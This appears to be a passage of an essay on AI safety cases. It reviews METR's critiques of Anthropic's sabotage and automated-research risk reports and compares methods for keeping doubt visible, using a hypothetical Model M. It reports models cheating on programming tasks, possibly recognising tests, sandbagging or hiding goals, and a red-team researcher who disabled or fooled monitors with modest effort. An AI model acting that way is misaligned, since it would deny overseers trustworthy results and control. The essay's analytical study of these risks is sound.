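| Review | Claims rated | Agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain | Significant problem with the reasoning |
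|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The rise from 3 problems to 8 exaggerates the difference between the two reports, because the October ratings describe a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to METR, while the March ratings describe a draft from before such revisions. After Anthropic revised that draft, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

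METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but partly for reasons that weren't in the reports. In March it wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In May it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. A reader who knows only that METR agreed would therefore think better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

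Weeks of public use are reasonable evidence that a model can't do a researcher's job, because somebody would probably have noticed if it could. They are much weaker evidence against slow sabotage, such as corrupting a later model's training data, which might do no visible harm for a long time.

METR's main disagreements about the sabotage reports concerned how much Anthropic's tests could reveal. In 2025 it thought Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't make obvious, though it considered this unlikely. In March 2026 its main worry, as with Model M's alignment tests, was that Opus 4.6 might behave well because it recognised a test. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR also knew of bad behaviour that those tests had missed, though none of it was severe. For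 example, the model had cheated in more than 10% of its attempts at one set of long programming tasks.

One of METR's most useful findings in 2025 came from asking Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. A reader could not have found this mistake whether the argument was presented as a diagram or as prose, because the authors didn't know about it.

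### "None of the participants believed"

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate its research was a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's account shows how the answers changed on their way into the report:

1. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and 11 employees chose it.
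2. Three others said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.
3. Anthropic contacted these five people, but not the other 11. Four changed to the lowest answer, and one never answered the question directly.
4. Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."
5. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low.

An employee who thought there was a 45% chance would have had to choose the lowest answer, so the survey can't distinguish that view from a belief that the chance was remote. The phrase "none believed" hides this limitation.

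Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had only read summaries of the conversations. METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed their answers, and learned about the missing answer only when Anthropic shared more information. In May, METR (2026) counted the missing answer as a significant problem in its original review, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

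### Whether prose helped or hindered

Several of METR's complaints are about how Anthropic set out its argument. In 2025 METR wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. In 2026 it found a passage that conflated the claim that staff would notice if misalignment spread to many copies of the model with the claim that an unnoticed spread wouldn't be catastrophic. METR also quoted two sentences for which Anthropic had given no reasoning. In the section on automated research, METR had to identify the main claims itself.

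A claim tree would have helped with some of this by putting the two claims in separate boxes, and CAE would have required a reason for each step. But GSN and CAE don't show which evidence matters most, so METR could have made its 2025 complaint about a diagram too. Anthropic had also given the sabotage reports more structure than ordinary prose by numbering the main claims and listing the ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe.

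The prose did better at expressing doubt. Anthropic's main conclusion was that the risk was "very low but not negligible", while DeepMind's top box stated that the model "could not" cause severe harm. This is one example of each format, and either company could have used the other's wording. The survey shows that prose can also leave out doubt.

### Newer reports, and reviews that outsiders can't check

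Later reports have included corrections to both wording and facts. In April 2026, three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a note clarifying that staff had looked for weaknesses by attacking one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers*, a blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated safeguards.

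Evidence can also come from trying to break a safeguard. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A reviewer could not have learned about this weakness, or why it might not matter yet, from a box labelled "monitoring".

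Outsiders have had varying access to the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, notes that a trust with the power to request an external review had not requested one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed one part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their work relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, as it could the earlier ones in 2026, but it made no redactions.

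METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public can therefore see that evidence is missing but has to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

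METR has tested OpenAI's models itself. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI completed for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. In its checklist for Anthropic, METR asked the company to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide an ability and that it had never seen the model fail tests on purpose. Either problem would be a defeater, and the developer can investigate it far more easily than an outsider can.

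METR later ran a pilot assessment of risks at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR cautions that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Have AI safety cases drifted from established practice?

Advocates of AI safety cases appeal to the method's history. Clymer and colleagues described it as a method that six British industries already used to present safety evidence, and Buhl and colleagues pointed to its use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues object that this history supports AI safety cases only if AI developers adopt the methods those industries used.

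Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have mostly borrowed only the name "safety case" and the idea of a written argument from other industries. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly start at release and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues would instead begin with a list of hazards and record what the developer did about each one during training, at release and afterwards. They warn that without this work a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves decisions already made.

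The DeepMind review supports part of this criticism. The reviewers found three informal descriptions of how sabotage might happen, but no log of hazards, no target for how much risk to allow, and no estimate of the remaining risk. They say these gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind.

Following established practice more closely might not help much. Ibrahim Habli, who is among those recommending it, warned in 2021 that the evidence for safety cases in those older industries was poor. The Nimrod's safety case failed even though the aircraft had a list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a GSN diagram about deception and dangerous weapons, but they don't test whether it helps anyone find faults.

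Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They disagree with Greenblatt less than it seems, since both sides would count a polished argument based on thin test results as a failure.

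### Readers who aren't looking for faults

The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report alone. These reviewers could find weak evidence in both a diagram and prose because they had time, expertise and a reason to be suspicious. An executive with an hour to read a risk report may have none of these.

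Nobody has measured how such readers respond to these documents. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a safety case doesn't by itself ensure that decision-makers understand the risks, but they didn't interview any. A simple test could use the survey of Anthropic's staff. Researchers could tell one group of managers that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, and another group that 15 put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and that one never answered directly. Both groups would then estimate the risk.

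## Ways of presenting evidence that keep doubt visible

Few executives have time to question a risk report as METR did, so safety engineers have proposed formats in which the author writes the weak points down beforehand. Most of the evidence for these formats comes from people who invented them, use them at work or sell them. Better experiments have tested how readers respond to stated doubt, but they used climate reports, news and medical research.

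### A separate confidence argument for each link

Safety cases often mix claims about the system ("the monitors cover every code base") with reasons to trust those claims ("experienced staff ran the trial"). In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues blamed this mixture for long, rambling cases in which weaknesses are easy to overlook. They proposed keeping only claims about the system in the main diagram and putting the reasons for trusting each link in a separate argument, which GSN marks with a small square on the arrow.

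This confidence argument must show that there is good reason to believe the link, that the author has looked for gaps in that reason, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap is acceptable if evidence against the link is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the case would hold up anyway. For a link to evidence, the author must show all this separately for whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate. Model M's alignment tests might be trustworthy, because staff ran and recorded them properly, but not appropriate, because M can recognise a test.

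The worked example is an insulin pump, and one link in the argument depends on the pump's design document being accurate. Hawkins and colleagues consider whether the word processor might have corrupted the document. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such a fault and tests of the real pump would reveal the error.

Being this thorough with the templates from Hawkins and colleagues would add at least 21 claims to the four in the Model M tree: three for the top step and six for each of the three links to evidence. Hawkins and colleagues accept that covering every link may be impractical in a large case, and would start with those that matter most for reducing risk. They report from "preliminary experience" that the main arguments became smaller and clearer, but they didn't test the format on readers.

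Hawkins later turned the idea into a routine. After drawing each level of the argument, the author lists challenges to it before going further. The author can then rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will use the system, or arrange to monitor for the problem. In his infusion pump example, listing challenges reveals that allergic reactions to the pump's materials are missing from the list of hazards. He leaves trials by independent developers to future work.

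He also expects the challenges to clutter the diagram and suggests showing them only when a reader asks for them. That would keep the main argument readable, but an executive in a hurry would probably see only the version without the challenges.

### What a test measured and what people take it to mean

Model M's case is weakest in the step from a test result to a claim about the system. Assurance 2.0, the method the DeepMind reviewers used, requires the author to write a claim about "something measured" before any claim about "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Planes returning from missions had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need more armour.

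Stating what was measured before what is recommended makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. For example, the claim "the fuselage needs more armour" leaves out that hits were counted only on planes that got home. Those planes had survived many hits to the fuselage, while planes with badly damaged engines tended not to return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

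The same split for Model M's alignment tests would make someone explain why behaviour during a test reveals M's aims.

Bloomfield and Rushby then ask how much the evidence should change people's minds. One of their measures is the logarithm of the ratio of confidence after seeing the evidence to confidence before. Evidence that raises an expert's confidence from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". Model M's alignment tests raised the reviewers' confidence from 80% to 85%, for a score of 0.03. Even a perfect test would score only 0.10 from 80%, because confidence can't rise above 100%. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the starting point in this way, so it is a better number to print beside a leaf.

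They also recommend looking for further evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who knew the earlier evidence. For Model M, good behaviour during ordinary work, when nothing suggests a test, might qualify.

Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with reasoning and examples, but they don't report whether it makes reviewers more accurate. The DeepMind review shows that the method can at least separate narrow claims about the tests from the broad claims that matter.

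### Eliminative argumentation

Another approach is to list the reasons to doubt each step of an argument, called defeaters, and try to show that each one is false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, base this on the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim should grow as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. Some defeaters rebut the claim or undercut the inference. Others undermine the evidence, for example by suggesting that staff ran the monitoring trial on an old version of the monitors.

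Their example is a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time the block runs. A single successful test runs three of the blocks.

| Type of defeater | How many | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| A block contains an egregious error | 4 | 3, by the test |
| The inference from the test to the claim is invalid | 1 | 1, by a proof |
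| The test evidence is unreliable, for example because it concerns an old version | 3 | 0 |

The score is 4/8. Goodenough and colleagues don't simplify this to 1/2, because it counts known doubts and is not a probability. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an egregious error, the probability that the program has none is 99.6% before the test and 99.9% after it. They find the count more informative than these probabilities because it shows what the test achieved and how many doubts are left.

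The score depends on how the author divides the argument. The program's code has two possible routes, and the test follows one. If the author lists a possible error for each route instead of each block, the same test eliminates one of two defeaters instead of three of four. For this reason, Goodenough and colleagues warn readers not to compare scores. Their score also gives every defeater equal weight, a problem they intended to work on. A company could therefore list 40 trivial doubts about Model M, eliminate them all, and report 40/41 without eliminating "M recognises tests". A reader would learn more from the remaining doubt than from the score.

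### A trial at CERN

Goodenough and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they still had to show their framework was useful. The most detailed attempt since then is *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), which uses public documents to build an eliminative argument about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The beams carry enough energy to wreck the machine, so the system has to remove them within a fraction of a millisecond when something goes wrong. The argument took 91.9 days of work and had 506 boxes, including 105 defeaters.

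Engineers at CERN, which runs the collider, reviewed the argument and agreed that 104 of the defeaters were relevant. The public documents didn't explain how the system dealt with ten of those, though CERN's internal documents may.

Viger and colleagues calculate that they identified 94% of the relevant doubts. The missing 6% are doubts raised during CERN's review, so the figure doesn't account for any that both groups missed. The researchers didn't compare their method with another one, and three of the four people who built the argument worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases.

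Each of the four people wrote the branch for a different subsystem, and together they found six places where one branch depended on another, all of them under defeaters. Listing doubts may therefore help a team notice connections between branches that a tree tends to hide.

AI can suggest doubts too. Viger, Murphy and colleagues tested 171 AI-generated defeaters on two industrial cases, one nuclear and one automotive. The developers of those cases confirmed 25% of them as reasonable doubts or real errors, though they may have dismissed some good objections to their own work.

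### Counter-cases

A counter-case is an argument that the system is unsafe. Its author should be trying to win, so that confirmation bias also leads someone to look for evidence of danger. For Model M, someone outside the safety team would begin with the claim "M will cause severe harm by sabotage", describe the most plausible way this could happen, and cite all the evidence that fits. The safety team would answer each step, and the decision-makers would read both arguments.

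In Pennington and Hastie's experiment, verdicts shifted most when only one side's evidence was in story order. This suggests giving the counter-case the same format and about the same length as the safety case, though executives may not respond as mock jurors did.

The closest thing to a test comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical equipment. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes six assurance cases that the company prepared between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. In 2018, the company asked the engineers preparing the case to argue that the same product was unsafe, and then to eliminate those arguments. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Thirteen were serious enough that the company had to ask its certification body for permission to fix them over time.

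Staff seem to have uncovered the problem largely by changing their question. They had first asked whether programmers published the results of an automatic code check with every change, and the answer was yes. They then asked whether anyone could think of a time when this hadn't happened, and some programmers said that people didn't always repeat the check after revising their code. These programmers had been uneasy about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

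Hobbs is describing his own company, and there was no control group. Some of the problems may have arisen after 2016, and a seventh review of any kind might have found a few of them. Still, 20 problems is a lot for a product that had passed six reviews, and asking the question the other way round takes almost no extra work.

Defeating a counter-case doesn't by itself show that a system is safe. Suppose the counter-case argues that M is dangerous because it secretly wants power, and the safety team shows that it doesn't. The conclusion is now unsupported, but M could still be dangerous for another reason. In Assurance 2.0, a claim with a false subclaim therefore counts as unsupported rather than false. A failed counter-case is good evidence of safety only if it covered most of the ways M could do harm.

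### Errors that several leaves share

After issuing a safety case, a company discovered that a piece of its test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but those tests were scattered across different branches of the argument tree. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) propose a method, prompted by this incident, for finding such connections in advance.

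The author labels each piece of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used and the dates. A program then lowers confidence in everything that shares a label and recalculates confidence in the main claim. In a made-up 105-box case for a train control system, the program flagged a 29-page report that one person had approved in less than three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting all her approvals reduced confidence in the main claim by 67.68%.

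Hobbs and colleagues themselves warn about results that look more precise than the guesses behind them, so "about two-thirds" would have been better. They found adding the labels by hand tedious, though software could collect most of them automatically. They also admit that people could easily defeat the check, because an approver who doesn't intend to read a report can wait a couple of days before signing it.

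Their formula for combining claims includes a term for whatever the argument's author has left out. In one example they set it to 0.1, so even someone certain that the team has identified and dealt with every hazard would be only 90% confident that the system's hazards are under control. This prevents a list that looks complete from producing complete confidence, although the 0.1 is a guess.

### Probability words, ranges and trust

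Readers may misunderstand a doubt even when an author records it carefully. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability words fixed meanings, so "very likely" means at least 90%. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the panel's authors meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official meanings were. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought the answers closer to the official meanings, and the pattern was similar across 17 languages.

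Describing a probability in words can make readers more doubtful than the writer intended, which is the opposite of uncertainty laundering. If executives read Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" this way, they will think the risk is higher than Anthropic does. A writer who has a number in mind can easily avoid this by stating it.

Some writers leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will stop trusting them. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. One of the experiments took place on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that the figure might be higher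 or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust little.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to print a range, but the range around an unemployment figure is usually narrow. An executive told that confidence in a safety claim could be anywhere from 50% to 85% might react more strongly. The experiments also measured trust, and a reader can trust a source while misjudging the strength of its evidence.

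### GRADE: how large an effect is, and how sure anyone can be

GRADE, a widely used system in medical research, separates two questions that people often confuse, which are how much a treatment helps and how certain that estimate is. For example, a drug might appear to halve deaths, but in two small, badly run trials. A GRADE summary gives the estimate in one column and rates the certainty of the evidence in another, as high, moderate, low or very low.

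Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Raters lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, disagree with one another, address a somewhat different question, or give imprecise results, or if unwelcome results seem to be missing. They can raise it for a few reasons, including a very large effect, so the rating isn't completely separate from the size of the effect.

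In a 2013 study, Reem Mustafa and colleagues tested how well raters agree. They asked 15 members of the group that develops GRADE to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the system. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of two raters rose from 0.27 to 0.72 among these members and from 0.31 to 0.66 among ten students. Everyone used GRADE second, so a second look at the evidence may explain part of the gain.

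Raters can also agree on a rating that is wrong. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues later found that the ratings poorly predicted which estimates would remain stable as new studies appeared.

GRADE's categories don't fit AI tests very well, because there are few randomised trials of whether a model has harmful aims. Its separate columns for the result and the certainty of the evidence would still be useful. For Model M's monitoring trial, "38 of 40 caught" would go in the result column, and the certainty rating would be lower because all the attempts were in one code base.

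### Model M on one page

These ideas can fit on one page for the executives deciding whether to use Model M. All the figures are invented, and many come from the earlier examples. The first table gives the evidence for each leaf.

| Leaf | What staff measured | Likelihood ratio | Confidence before and after | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M has no aim that would lead it to sabotage | M passed the alignment tests | 1.4 | 0.80, then 0.85 | M may behave well because it recognises tests |
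| M lacks the skill | M failed 47 of 50 sabotage tasks | 3 | 0.75, then 0.90 | M may have failed on purpose |
| Monitoring would catch an attempt within a day | Monitors caught 38 of 40 staged attempts, all in one code base | 6 | 0.60, then 0.90 | M's own attempts may look different |

The second table covers the argument as a whole.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | M will not cause severe harm by secretly sabotaging work inside the company |
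| Logic | The case needs all three leaves, because no single set of tests covers every kind of sabotage |
| Warrants for the leaves | Models with harmful aims would fail the alignment tests about 30% of the time; M tried its best at the sabotage tasks; the staged attempts resemble real ones |
| Warrant for the top step | If all three leaves are true, M has no other known way to cause this harm. Doubt: 0.10, because an outsider could hide instructions in files that M reads |
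| Causes nobody has listed | Doubt: 0.05 |
| Shared sources of error | If M recognises tests, all three results are suspect. The same team designed the sabotage tasks and the staged attempts |
| Confidence from this argument | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Findings that would reverse the decision | M hides a flaw in real code; a second team gets M to complete most of the sabotage tasks; a tester imitating M gets past the monitors during ordinary work |

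The lower end of the range is 0.50, which comes from the sum-of-doubts rule. The doubts are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 for the leaves, 0.10 for the known problem with the top step, and 0.05 for unlisted causes, for a total of 0.50. The last two replace the single doubt of 0.15 about the warrant in the earlier calculation. The upper end is 0.85 because confidence in the whole can't exceed confidence in its weakest necessary part. If all the doubts were independent, confidence would be about 0.59.

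The lower end would have been 0.60 with the reviewers' original 0.95 for the first leaf, so working out what the alignment tests could reveal lowered it by 0.10. The range also depends on the entry for the logic. If any one leaf were enough, the range would be 0.75 to 0.90, with the top step setting the upper end.

The 0.50 means that the argument might have an even chance of failing. An executive could easily misread it as an even chance of disaster, but M could turn out to be harmless even if the argument fails. If the reviewers think severe harm would follow in one in ten of the cases where the argument fails, and in none where it holds, the risk of severe harm is between 1.5% and 5%. The page should also include that range and the assumption behind it.

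### What each addition costs

Some of this advice follows from probability theory and some has support from experiments, but a good deal of it is judgement.

| Addition | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the case needs all leaves or any one | The authors have to agree on the logic | Probability theory |
| Likelihood ratios | Staff need models known to have harmful aims to test on, or they have to guess | Probability theory for the rule, often judgement for the numbers |
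| Main defeater for each leaf | The author chooses which doubt to print, and the others disappear from the page | Experience at QNX and CERN, without comparison groups |
| Shared sources of error | Tedious records that people can game | Probability theory for why they matter, one made-up case for the method |
| Written warrants | Many more claims if each warrant gets its own full argument | Judgement and "preliminary experience" |
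| A line for unlisted causes | There is no data behind the number | Experiments show that readers neglect such causes, but this remedy is a judgement |
| A numerical range | Readers may misread it or quote only the end they like | Experiments with the public on climate statements and news |
| Findings that would reverse the decision | The author can choose findings that will never turn up | Judgement |

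The line for unlisted causes may be the weakest of these methods. The car fault tree had a branch for other problems, and people still assigned it too little probability. A reviewer could give the probability on that line some basis by listing hazards before seeing the company's list. The hazards that only the reviewer listed would show how much the company tends to miss.

The page could also create false confidence. It adds more than 20 numbers to a tree that had none, and most of them are estimates. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples show how a calculated total can hide a worthless leaf, and an executive may assume that anyone who writes "1.4" has measured something. The company could reduce this risk by rounding heavily and marking each number as measured or guessed. In most companies today, the likelihood ratio for the alignment tests would probably be a guess.

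The company can test whether managers use the numbers before it relies on them. It could give some managers the page with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 for the alignment tests and others the same page with a ratio of 14, leaving the calculated confidences out of both. Starting from 80%, the first group should end up about 85% confident that M has no harmful aim, and the second about 98%. If the two groups give much the same answer, the managers aren't using the ratio, and the company should explain it better or take it off the page.
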